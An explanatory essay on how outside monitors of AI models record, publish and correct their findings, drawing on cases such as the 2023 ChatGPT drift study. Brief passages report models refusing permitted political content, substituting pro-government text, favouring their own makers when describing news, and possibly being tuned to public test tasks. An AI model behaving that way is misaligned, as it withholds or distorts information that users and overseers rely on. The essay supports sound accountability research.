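# Publishing raw responses and correcting errors in independent monitoring of AI models

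## What outside monitors do and why their claims are hard to check

Independent monitors of AI models put questions to a model and publish claims about how it behaves. A monitor may be a university group, a newsroom, a non-profit or a single researcher, but it must be independent of the provider, the company that makes the model available, whether or not that company also trained it.

Outside monitors look for different kinds of problems. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the firm Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots on behalf of a non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported the study for the broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reported that in October's data 13.9% of answers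 about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave wrong or outdated information one time in three. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) addressed the concern that models refuse to write political criticism.

A reader who doubts one of these findings can often check it only against the records the monitor kept. Asking the chatbot again cannot settle the matter, because the same question can get a different answer a minute later, and the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model since.

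### From a prompt to a headline

In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. One of the four tasks was to tell whether a number is prime.

Each test began with a prompt, the text sent to the model. A typical prompt asked whether 17077 is a prime number and told the model to think step by step before answering yes or no. The choice of prompts can introduce errors, because the questions may not represent the skill they are meant to measure, and a different wording might have produced a different answer.

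A program then sent the prompt in a request that also named the model and fixed some settings. Chen and colleagues named two model snapshots, which are dated versions that the provider says it keeps fixed, and set the "temperature" to 0.1. A language model writes in small pieces, choosing each one at random from a list of candidates weighted by probability. This is called sampling, and the temperature controls how often an unlikely candidate is chosen. At 0.1 the answers vary only a little. A monitor can make a mistake at this step by naming the wrong version or using settings that ordinary users never have.

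When asked whether 17077 is prime, the March snapshot of GPT-4 wrote out four steps of working and returned the correct answer, "yes," while the June snapshot returned only "no," with no working. Any single response from a provider may be a fluke of sampling, may stop halfway, or may be an error message that a poorly written program records as an answer.

A grader, which can be a person, a program or another AI model, then turns the response into a score. Graders can mark the form of an answer and miss its content. When asked in March whether 17077 is prime, GPT-3.5 tended to say "No" first and then reason to the correct conclusion that it is, and it got no credit.

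The monitor then averaged the results. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 500 questions correctly in March and 2.4% in June, or 488 correct answers against 12. An average misleads when the monitor drops failed requests unevenly, changes a rule partway through, or treats an unbalanced set of questions as representative.

Finally, on 19 July, the magazine Fortune ran a story by Confino (2023), *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem*, whose full title put the fall at 98% to 2%. The headline referred to two snapshots of a model as "ChatGPT" and to 500 prime numbers as "a simple math problem". Confino's opening sentence was more careful and spoke of "certain tasks", but more people see a headline than read the sentence under it.

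### The developer's route and the app

Monitors and members of the public usually reach a model in different ways. Most monitors use an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to an address called an endpoint and get text back. They can send thousands of prompts this way with little labour. The public uses a consumer application such as the ChatGPT website, where the provider adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. The provider may also add web search, filters and notes from earlier chats. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, objects that the API is not what people using chatbots encounter.

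Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts through the API and the chatbot interface to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. They tried adding publicly circulated system prompts and varying the sampling settings, but could not reliably close the gap. Part of the gap may come from comparing two slightly different models, because providers do not generally reveal which exact version answers in the app.

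A monitor that reports which sources a chatbot cites is measuring something far less stable than one that reports what the chatbot advises. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' health questions to OpenAI's models three times through the API and three times through the app. With web search on, repeated answers to the same question through the same route shared only about 17–18% of the webpages they cited. Between the API and the app, the overlap was 10.9%. The medical content of the answers varied much less.

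The choice of interface also became part of the argument over the voting study. According to McQue, Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The non-profit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface. Outsiders can weigh those two statements only if the monitor's record shows which interface each answer came from.

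### What critics found in the published answers

Chen and colleagues released their test questions and the models' responses along with the paper. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University examined them and pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. Such a test gives a score of 100% to a model that always answers yes and 0% to one that always answers no.

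Narayanan and Kapoor therefore added the composite numbers that the test had lacked. They chose 500 from the same range, each the product of two primes, and left out any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit would not give the answer away. GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that none of the four versions could really do the task and that only which answer they tended to guess had changed.

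Their other objection concerned computer code. On 50 easy problems from the programming site LeetCode, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered had dropped from 52% to 10%. But the June version had put formatting marks around its programs, of the kind used to display code neatly on web pages, and LeetCode's automatic judge rejected programs with these marks. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that nobody had tested whether the code was correct, which is not quite fair, since the judge accepts only programs that pass its tests. Still, correct programs with formatting marks failed along with incorrect ones, so the 10% figure doesn't show how many programs were correct.

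Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the set of primes in the second version of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, dated 1 August 2023. As part of the revision, they also rescored the code after removing the extra text.

| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes (first version) | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
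| 500 primes and 500 composites (revised) | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Code as delivered (first version) | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Code without the added text (revised) | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

The result for code reversed, showing that GPT-4's programs had improved. There was still a real change, because GPT-4 no longer followed the prompt's instruction to return only code, which would break software that feeds the answer straight into another program. But this change in following instructions is weak evidence of a change in programming skill.

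The prime-number result is harder to judge. The revised gap is smaller but still wide, and its size depends on which composites are in the test. The paper's breakdown implies that GPT-4 got 352 of the 500 composites right in March and 499 in June. Chen and colleagues had drawn their composites at random, so many were even or ended in 5, and the March version could spot those. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed these easy cases from their set. On a test that paired the primes with Narayanan and Kapoor's composites, the March version would have scored near 50%, much like the June version.

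The two sides disagreed about a single response. Asked whether 19997 is prime, the March version of GPT-4 listed the primes it needed to try as divisors, wrote that none of them divides 19997, and answered yes. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the model was pretending to check, while Chen and colleagues printed the same text as an example of correct reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the line between checking and pretending to check is unclear, but readers can judge the response for themselves. Nobody could have had this argument from the percentages alone, and the critics closed by thanking Chen and colleagues for making the experiments so easy to reproduce. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still held that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost capability, which seems the better reading of these data.

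### Why monitors want to keep asking

A comparison of two dates, however well done, leaves out everything before, between and after. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, give four reasons why language models are hard to study:

- Models are dynamic. Their output varies at random, and providers adjust models and system prompts, sometimes without announcing it.
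- The output is ephemeral. An AI answer on a search page vanishes when the user closes the page, and no researcher can find out later what a model would have replied last year to a question nobody put to it.
- Providers embed models in larger products, whose filters and tools alter the result.
- Models are increasingly personalized, through memory features that store facts about each user.

They therefore argue for continuous monitoring, in which systems put the same questions to many models every day or week and keep the answers, much as social scientists have long followed panels of households. The case is strong for the problems of change and disappearance but weaker for the other two, because a program that sends prompts through an API misses most of what the app adds and has no personal history for the model to draw on.

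Metaxa helped to build a working example, AI Watchman, which Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. Every two weeks a program asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics. It counts a refusal when the response contains an error code or a phrase from a list, such as "I can't repeat". This method misses less explicit refusals. When asked to repeat a passage on Taiwan, DeepSeek's model at one point returned different text that called the island an "inalienable part of China", which the program does not count as a refusal. Models also word their refusals differently, and GPT-5 needed an almost entirely new list.

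Two of the project's results involved current political issues. GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025, during the fighting in Gaza. According to Metaxa and Engler, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from none to 20% in the week of 2 September, as Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication, and returned to the baseline a week later. These percentages are based on small counts. The abortion figure came from two pages, and the rise on Israel amounts to four pages at most, because the project kept no more than ten pages per topic.

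Because AI Watchman sends each prompt only once per round, the team later ran a few prompts 100 times each on GPT-4.1, which had also begun refusing more on abortion. The model explicitly refused to repeat the page "Abortion" 88 times and "History of abortion" all 100 times, and it never refused a control page about skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular rounds had never recorded a refusal for that page. Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals on abortion probably increased, but they had no comparable set of 100 runs from before the rise, so the size of the increase is unknown.

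They were careful about causes, writing that the patterns "could be artifacts of nondeterminism or other system updates". Metaxa and Engler likewise say that the data cannot prove a causal link. Metaxa and Engler now recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times, which would give better evidence but cost more. Dai and colleagues put a year of weekly single runs at $11,180 to $14,300. At the same prices, the repeated runs would cost roughly $170,000 to $360,000 a year for three models.

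### What it means to check a claim

When people ask whether a finding holds up, they may want to know whether someone else can redo the arithmetic from the data. Doing this for the revised ChatGPT paper reveals an error. One of its tables puts GPT-4's June accuracy on prime and composite numbers at 49.6%, where the main figure has 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's March accuracy at 56.8%, where the figure has 49.6%. The paper also breaks the answers down into right and wrong for each kind of number, and those parts add up to the figure's values, so the table is wrong.

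Someone checking a claim may also want to know whether a new test would give the same result. To judge that, a monitor has to measure how often the same model gives different answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues did this by running an opinion survey twice on each of two versions of GPT-3.5. Between runs, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% changed, far more than chance variation would explain. A new test also requires the old model to still be available, and providers retire models.

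Finally, they may want to know whether a stranger can trace the claim from the headline through the average to the underlying responses. AI Watchman's website allows this because each entry links to the exact version of the Wikipedia page and shows what the model returned. Elsewhere, the link between a claim and its evidence is easily lost. Metaxa and Engler cite "a 2024 analysis" that found ChatGPT getting worse at code generation and mathematics. The description fits the journal version of the 2023 study, which Price (2024) listed in *Journal Article* when the Harvard Data Science Review published it. A reader who takes it for new research counts the same evidence twice and doesn't learn that the code improved once the formatting was removed.

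A claim can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. The arithmetic behind "98% to 2%" was sound, and when Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the test, they too found that the June version of GPT-4 skipped its working and answered only yes or no. But the headline did not hold up once somebody read the questions and the answers. Some people conclude that monitors should publish everything, including each response exactly as it arrived, so that anyone can make the same check. Others think monitors should publish less, because published test questions can end up in a model's training data and spoil the test.

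## The case for publishing every response exactly as received

Supporters of full publication regard the monitor's stored responses as the evidence itself, because nobody can repeat a test on a model that has changed or is no longer available. *Provenance and archiving*, a guide to the LLMRagent software package for experiments with language models, treats the model as a laboratory instrument. Nobody can check the result without a log of what the researcher asked, which version of the model was used and whether anything failed.

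Supporters also argue that outsiders find errors that authors miss, as critics did when they noticed that the 2023 ChatGPT study had tested only prime numbers. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a similar case, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played repeated games under sixteen invented personas. One persona cooperated in 33% of opening moves when the game was likely to end soon and in 75% when it was likely to go on, which counted as a response to incentives under a rule Nakajima had fixed in advance. AI models acting as outside reviewers pointed out that the rule accepted a pass from any of 32 combinations of persona and wording, which raises the odds that one passes by luck. Nakajima reanalysed the stored responses without querying the model again and downgraded the result from a finding to a question for a later study.

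Some errors are found only when somebody reads the responses. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, tested how well AI graders tell a correct answer from an invented one, and used language models to write the invented answers for the Turkish half of the test. A grader called GLM picked the correct answer 96% of the time in English but only 64% in Turkish. The gap remained when Ballı increased the number of questions from 50 to 500. There was a plausible explanation for it, and an experiment that changed which model wrote the invented answers seemed to confirm that explanation. Ballı found the error by reading the answers. The program had applied the graders' length limit of five tokens (the small pieces in which a model writes) to one of the writing models as well, so its answers broke off after a few words. When the limit was raised to 300 tokens,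 the gap disappeared.

Ballı found the fault alone, so this is direct evidence only for reading responses, not for publishing them. But publication lets more skeptical readers check the raw text, which an author who has already explained a result has little reason to revisit. Ballı has released the log of about 17,800 calls.

If a monitor publishes only its conclusions and a few examples, readers may inherit its mistakes. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain in which six AI agents each filed a report, planted a fault at one step, and asked another model to work out where the fault had entered. When the agents were built on GPT-4.1 Mini, often none of them named the right step. In those cases, the auditing model found it 4.1% of the time from the agents' reports and 60.3% of the time from the original documents. Agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 named the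 right step more often, and with them the auditing model did about equally well overall from the reports (63.2%) and the documents (63.3%). The auditors were language models and the supply chain was invented, so this is only indirect evidence about human readers. But it suggests that raw material matters most when the summary is wrong, which readers can't tell from the summary alone.

### What to save for each request

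*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sets out what companies should log about their own AI systems. It recommends a chronological record that auditors can search and nobody can alter without leaving a trace. A monitor needs a similar record on a smaller scale, with one entry for every request it sends, including the ones that fail.

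| Field | What the monitor saves | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Request body | The exact text sent to the endpoint, with any instructions that came before the question | See whether the wording invited the answer |
| Settings | Temperature, length limit and the rest, plus a list of the settings the monitor left out | Spot where the provider's defaults applied |
| Model name returned | The name in the response, which may differ from the name in the request | Learn that "gpt-4o-mini" meant the snapshot of 18 July 2024 |
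| Response identifier | The code that the provider attaches to the response | Ask the provider to look up the same exchange |
| Time | When the request left and when the response arrived | Place the answer before or after an update |
| Reason for stopping | The provider's code for why the text ended | Separate finished answers from cut-off ones |
| Full text | Everything that came back, before any cleaning | Grade it again |
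| Failed calls and retries | Each attempt, with its error message | Check that failures did not skew the average |
| Grader's prompt and verdict | The grader's name, instructions, score and reasons | Disagree with the grader |

Settings are harder to record than they look. Nakajima's program fixed the temperature at 0.7 and the length limit at 16 tokens. It also set a sampling control called top_p to 1.0, but the connecting software left that value out of the message it sent. Three other settings never appeared in the program. The provider's defaults applied to all four, and a provider can change a default without telling anyone. Publishing a configuration file therefore doesn't show what the monitor sent, which only the request body records.

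Most published results come with far less than this. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, gathered more than 200,000 test results from papers, leaderboards and software logs into one database. Averaged across the 31 reporting formats they found, 23% of results included the temperature, 23% the length limit and 27% the platform that served the model. Across all individual results, the platform was missing or unknown for 98%. That figure is mostly due to academic papers, which supplied most of the results, but monitors often publish in the same way.

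Failed calls belong in the record too. In the last two phases of Nakajima's study, the log contains 30,421 requests and 30,397 responses. The difference of 24 matches the number of provider failures Nakajima disclosed, so anyone can check that number against the log.

### Why bytes matter

A computer stores text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and two texts that look the same on a screen can consist of different bytes. For example, Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has two ways to write the last letter of "café", either as a single character or as a plain "e" followed by an accent that the screen draws on top of it. In UTF-8, the usual way of turning Unicode into bytes, c, a, f and the plain "e" take one byte each, while the single "é" and the separate accent take two each. The word therefore takes 5 bytes with the single "é" and 6 with the separate accent.

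| How the last letter is written | Bytes, in hexadecimal | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One character | 63 61 66 C3 A9 | 5 |
| Plain "e" and a combining accent | 63 61 66 65 CC 81 | 6 |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the bytes of a file. The common function SHA-256 returns 64 hexadecimal digits whether the file holds one word or a million responses. The same bytes always give the same hash, and in practice any change gives a completely different one, so the two versions of "café" have unrelated hashes. A reader who sees only that the hashes differ can't tell whether software changed an accent or somebody rewrote the answer. For its hashes to be useful, a monitor therefore has to keep the bytes exactly as it received them.

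Grading programs compare bytes too. A program that counts refusals by searching for "I can't repeat" with a straight apostrophe will miss the same words with a curly apostrophe, which is a different character and takes three bytes instead of one. If the monitor has already tidied the punctuation in its published copy, outsiders will see a refusal that the program did not count and won't be able to tell why. In the 2023 dispute over GPT-4's code, correct programs failed because of a few formatting marks around them. If the researchers had stripped those marks before saving the responses, nobody could have shown that the marks caused the failures.

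Most damage of this kind happens by accident. Windows programs traditionally end each line with two bytes, while Linux and Mac programs use one. Git, which many researchers use to share files, can convert between the two when somebody downloads a file. Most providers send their responses as JSON, a text format made of labelled fields. When a program reads a JSON file and saves it again, it usually preserves the content but changes the bytes. It may alter the spacing or the order of the fields, or write "é" as the six characters \u00e9, as the programming language Python does by default. "Café" then takes 9 bytes. Spreadsheets are worse because an Excel cell holds at most 32,767 characters, so longer answers lose their endings.

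Monitors can preserve each response exactly as received by writing it to disk before any program interprets it, computing its hash immediately, and doing all further work on a copy. They must keep the secret key that identifies their account out of the record, but the key is normally sent outside the request body, so the body can stay intact.

An answer that the provider cut off at a length limit is a different problem, because the text is exactly what the provider sent but can look like a deliberately brief answer. Many providers return a code with each response, such as "stop" when the model finished and "length" when it reached the limit. Counting these codes would probably have revealed Ballı's five-token limit on the first day. Ballı also had to turn off a Gemini model's hidden reasoning, which would otherwise have used up the tokens meant for the answer.

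### How to freeze a data snapshot

Exact copies of individual responses don't help much if the collection keeps changing. A monitor can save a fixed version of everything a set of claims is based on, as follows.

1. It gathers the requests, responses, scores and code, and writes a list of all the files.
2. It computes the hash of each file and puts it next to the file's name in the list.
3. It computes one more hash over the list itself. Because the list contains every file's hash, a change to any file changes its line in the list, and so changes this final hash as well.
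4. It sends the final hash to an outside timestamping service, which signs it together with the date. The service receives only the 64 digits and learns nothing about the data, so the monitor can do this weeks before it publishes.
5. It gives the snapshot a version number and prints the number and the final hash in its report.
6. It keeps old versions online. When the monitor corrects something, it issues version 1.1 and leaves version 1.0 where it was.

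People who cited the old number need to see where it came from, and readers of a correction need to see what changed. Batzner and colleagues follow the same principle in their database, where nobody may edit an accepted record, and corrections and retractions are separate entries. Nakajima left the original discussion of results in place, including the interpretation that the reviewers overturned, and put the corrections beside it.

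To verify a snapshot, a reader downloads the files, computes their hashes with any standard tool and compares them with the list. The reader then hashes the list and compares the result with the hash in the report and in the timestamp. If everything matches, the reader has the same files that the monitor froze, although a match can't prove that the files were a true record.

A reader can then check the headline number. The revised ChatGPT study of 2023 reported that GPT-4 had an accuracy of 84.0% in March. To reproduce that figure from the individual scores, a reader would select the rows for that version of the model and confirm that there are 1,000 of them, half for prime numbers and half for composites. The model got 488 primes and 352 composites right, which is 840 out of 1,000, or 84.0%. This calculation assumes the scores are correct, so a more thorough reader would also rerun the grading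 program on the raw responses and look for answers whose score changes. Ballı also recommends reading 15 to 20 raw texts for each condition before computing any statistics.

### What readers can do with real releases

Nakajima's release comes closest to this ideal. A single command checks 4,916 runs of the games without contacting any provider. For the earliest phase, the program rebuilds every prompt, looks up the stored response by its hash, reads the model's move from the raw text and recalculates the payoffs. All 4,896 runs that involved a language model replay byte for byte. The other 20 used fixed strategies, so the program recalculates them. The replay shows that the results follow from the stored responses, but not how GPT-4.1 would behave today. Nakajima also acknowledges that the earliest phase has no response identifiers or hashes of the request bodies.

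*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether AI models treat their own makers leniently. It asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI did treat their makers leniently. The published data is easier to read than to verify. It is a table with one row per response, containing the story's headline, date and link, the prompt, the model's full answer, any error, and the grader's name, instructions, scores and reasons.

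The largest effect was for xAI, at 0.148. On this scale 0 means no favouritism, and 1 would mean that a company's models are entirely favourable about their maker and entirely unfavourable about everyone else. Finke and Casper estimated this with a statistical model that allows for some AI models being more favourable than others, some stories being worse, some prompts being more leading and some graders being stricter. Favouritism is the difference that remains when a company's models discuss their own maker. The scores, models, stories, templates and graders have their own columns, so a reader can fit the same model again without paying for new responses.

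The rows also contain oddities that an average hides. In May 2024, Google Cloud accidentally deleted the account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. When a prompt asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to summarise the story and what it meant for Google's trustworthiness, one of the answers was, in full, "UniSuper, an". The grader, GPT-5.5, recognised this as a fragment but still scored it 4.33 out of 5 for favourability to Google, because it left out all the bad news. A different grader gave 2.33 to a complete answer from the same model to the same prompt. One row among thousands cannot change the result much, and Finke and Casper found no favouritism in Google's models. But anyone with the table can search for other very short answers and check how much they affect the result.

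In another row, the grader's call failed. The table shows an error message and −1 for each of the three component scores. It is right to keep the failure in the table, but a reader who averages those columns without checking for −1 values will get a wrong number.

The table doesn't record why each response stopped, so readers can't tell from it why Gemini stopped after two words. It also omits the time of each request, the temperature, and the name and identifier returned with each response. Finke and Casper reached all the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other companies' computers. Using OpenRouter matters most for openly available models such as Meta's Llama, which many companies host, because the same model can give different results on different hosts, as Batzner and colleagues note.

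Readers can redo all the arithmetic in Arslan's study, but they can't yet check how the raw responses became data. The study made 345,600 requests for each of two models, and the raw responses come to 5.6 GB. Arslan promises to archive them on publication and has meanwhile released the code, the random seeds that regenerate the test cases, and the processed data behind every figure. However, Arslan dropped every episode that contained an invalid response, and only the raw text would show whether those responses were unusable or the program had parsed them incorrectly.

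### Shared formats for individual responses

Readers will not check many monitors if they have to learn a new file layout for each one. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a large testing project at Stanford University, saves each test run in a folder with a fixed set of files. One file describes the set-up, another holds every prompt and output with its time, a third gives the scores for each question, and a fourth gives the averages.

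Because HELM's records are public, Batzner and colleagues could rerun three models on fourteen of its tests and compare the results answer by answer. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed, which is roughly what they would expect from chance variation in sampling. On a reasoning test, the official answers from Pythia, a family of open models, were empty, and HELM had scored them as zero. In the rerun, the same models produced text and earned low scores above zero. A reader who saw only the average of zero could conclude that the models cannot reason at all, and could tell only from the stored responses that there was nothing to grade. The cause of the empty answers is unknown because the records lack details of how the models were running at the time.

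A third test could not be compared because the official run and the rerun used different questions. Both runs selected questions by the same procedure, but the order of rows in the underlying data had changed. A monitor that publishes its selection procedure but not its questions risks the same problem.

The format that Batzner and colleagues designed for their database is also called Every Eval Ever. Each test run has a summary record of the source, model, settings and scores. An optional second file holds the individual prompts and responses, one per line. The summary can include that file's hash and line count, so a reader can tell whether the file is complete. The software leaves unreported settings visibly blank instead of filling in likely values. The database also keeps conflicting results. Meta's LLaMA 65B model has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test, MMLU, because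 two groups used different testing software, and the database lists both scores with their sources.

Making the response file optional was a compromise, because requiring it would have excluded most existing results, whose authors never released the responses. The conversion also rewrites the data, so the format doesn't preserve the exact bytes. For HELM, the software merges two files into one line per question and standardises model names. Monitors that use the format should therefore publish their original logs as well.

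### Cost, copyright and personal data

The main argument for publishing less is that published questions may end up in training data. People who object to full publication also raise three practical problems.

Cost is the weakest of these. Arslan's 5.6 GB averages at most about 8 kilobytes per request, and all of it would fit on a cheap memory stick. Collecting responses costs much more than storing them. The AI Watchman team put the cost of asking three models weekly questions for a year at $11,180 or more. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so each released response may save someone else from paying to collect it again. The main expense is labour, since someone has to document the files, check them for secrets and keep them online for years.

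Copyright is a harder problem because Finke and Casper pasted whole news articles into their prompts, and they could not simply republish several hundred pages of other people's journalism. They removed the article text from the released prompts and left the headline, date and link, so that readers can fetch the article and rebuild the prompt. This works only while the article stays online and unchanged. Finke and Casper failed to get the full text of 19 of the 225 stories they had chosen. The release also has no hash of the original prompts, so readers cannot check whether a rebuilt prompt matches what the model received.

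Personal data raises a similar problem. A monitor may test models with real patients' health questions or real voters' questions, and a model may name a private person in its answer. LLMRagent hashes the original text, then deletes the words the researcher has listed from the stored copy and keeps the hash. A monitor can do the same with a longer passage, leaving a marker that gives the passage's length and the reason for removing it, and storing the original somewhere safe. If a dispute arises, the monitor can show the original to a trusted outsider, who computes the hash and confirms that this is the text behind the published entry.

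*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for analysing safety hazards. The tool logs the time, model, temperature, length and any error for each call, but by default it stores only hashes of the prompt and response. Someone who already has a response can confirm that it matches the log, but nobody else can find out what the model wrote or spot the kind of error that Ballı found by reading.

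Even light redaction limits what readers can check. One of Finke and Casper's three scores measures whether an answer leaves out facts that are bad for the company, and readers can't judge that without the article. If the monitor computes a single hash over the whole original, readers of the redacted copy can't verify the untouched parts either. Hashing each passage separately solves this, but someone could then recover a short redacted passage by guessing. For example, a computer can hash every possible phone number until one matches. The monitor can prevent this by adding a long random string to the passage before hashing it and keeping that string private.

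The hash is also useful only while the original exists. If a patient withdraws consent and the monitor has to delete the question, the hash stays in the published list, but nobody can check it.

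## The case for publishing less

Most people who want monitors to publish less accept that outsiders with a full record can find errors. They object that the same record reaches companies that train models and people who want to misuse them, and that publication can't be undone, whereas a monitor can still release private questions later. Some therefore want monitors to hold back part of their test material. Others would have qualified auditors examine confidential evidence and publish only their conclusions.

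### How published questions lose their value

Providers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, which can include published tests. A model trained on a test's questions and answers may score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure, a problem researchers call contamination.

On 8 July 2026 the Canadian AI Safety Institute published *What information should AI evaluators share?*, in which it argues for selective disclosure by all evaluators, including providers' own testers and independent monitors. The institute treats openness as the default and wants evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the methods, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty of the results and any conflicts of interest. But it would withhold methods for getting past a model's safeguards, test questions that could reach training data, and datasets with dangerous content, such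 as detailed questions and answers about making weapons. The public would still learn how the evaluators built and checked a dangerous dataset, perhaps with a few invented examples. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more, and the provider would get the details of any weakness it needs to fix.

The institute doubts that milder protections are enough. Some evaluators put a "canary string", a unique marker, into published test files to help detect whether a model has trained on them. But text on the open web is hard to keep out of training data, and a provider can use a published test to generate similar questions and train on those. The institute therefore thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk much, though it doesn't specify the exact proportion.

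A provider can spoil a test question without training a model on it. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked chatbots and search engines 30 questions about false stories that Russia, China and Iran had promoted. NPR then showed Microsoft the questions on which the AI summaries in its search engine, Bing, had failed, and Bing no longer produces summaries for those questions. This helps anyone who searches for one of them, but a monitor that reused them would record an improvement that may not extend to any other question.

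### METR's public and private tasks

METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems complete long tasks, keeps most of its test private. In March 2026 it checked whether the public part had affected its results.

METR's main measure is the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. "Length" here means how long the task takes a human, not how long the model runs. Each model attempts about 230 tasks, typically eight times each, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results:

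p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 1/2. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1 would succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks and a third of 24-hour tasks.

About 15% of the tasks are public: one of the 66 very short tasks, 28 of the 157 in the HCAST collection, and all five in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. METR asks developers not to train on them. When it recalculated the models' time horizons without the public tasks, most changed by 5–10%, some up and some down. But the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then the longest METR had measured, fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

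Contamination would produce a drop like this. METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR also found that the drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts at four of those problems, compared with 0% to 50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. These are optimisation problems, and Opus 4.6 seems to be good at optimisation in general. METR therefore suspects that the gap mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a result. Its published margins of error often extend from half the estimate to double it, and a 40% drop fits within that range.

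METR's explanation is plausible, but its comparison can't confirm it. All five RE-Bench problems are public, so removing the public tasks also removes a whole type of task. The score would then fall whether the model had done well on those problems because of contamination or because of real skill at that type. Testing it on private problems of the same type would distinguish the two explanations. Without such problems, outsiders can only rely on Anthropic's statement that it did not train on the tasks.

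Critics of the time horizon argue that private tasks offer little protection when their topics are public. HCAST's documentation describes each task. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of roughly one to four hours, and METR's data then held only 14 tasks of that length, most of them probably cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A provider could buy or generate similar problems and train on them without seeing the originals. Solving just one or two more tasks could noticeably raise its model's score. This could happen unintentionally, since providers want their models to improve at these skills anyway.

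The critics haven't shown that any provider gamed the measure, and other collections of tasks show a similar upward trend. Their argument also weakens the case for secrecy, since they could count those 14 tasks only because METR had published the task lengths. If METR had kept the lengths private, fewer people would have known how little evidence there was in that range.

### What NewsGuard publishes and what it shares on request

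NewsGuard has audited chatbots regularly since 2024, and it publishes its method in much more detail than its evidence. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, each audit takes 10 false claims from the company's catalogue and tests each one with three prompts, so each chatbot gets 30 prompts. One prompt comes from an innocent user seeking the facts, one assumes that the claim is true, and one comes from a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation. Analysts mark every answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim with only a caveat urging caution counts as misinformation.

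For the first year, NewsGuard published only averages across all the chatbots. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends this policy on the grounds that every chatbot had the same weaknesses and that naming the worst would distract from an industry-wide problem. The companies were better informed than the public, since an early audit offered to give each company its own scores for free. NewsGuard (2025) published individual chatbots' scores for the first time in September 2025 and reported that the chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time on average, up from 18% a year earlier.

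The full reports are still not open to everyone. The web page for NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a headline rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots. Readers must fill in a form with their details to download the report from the next audit, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026).

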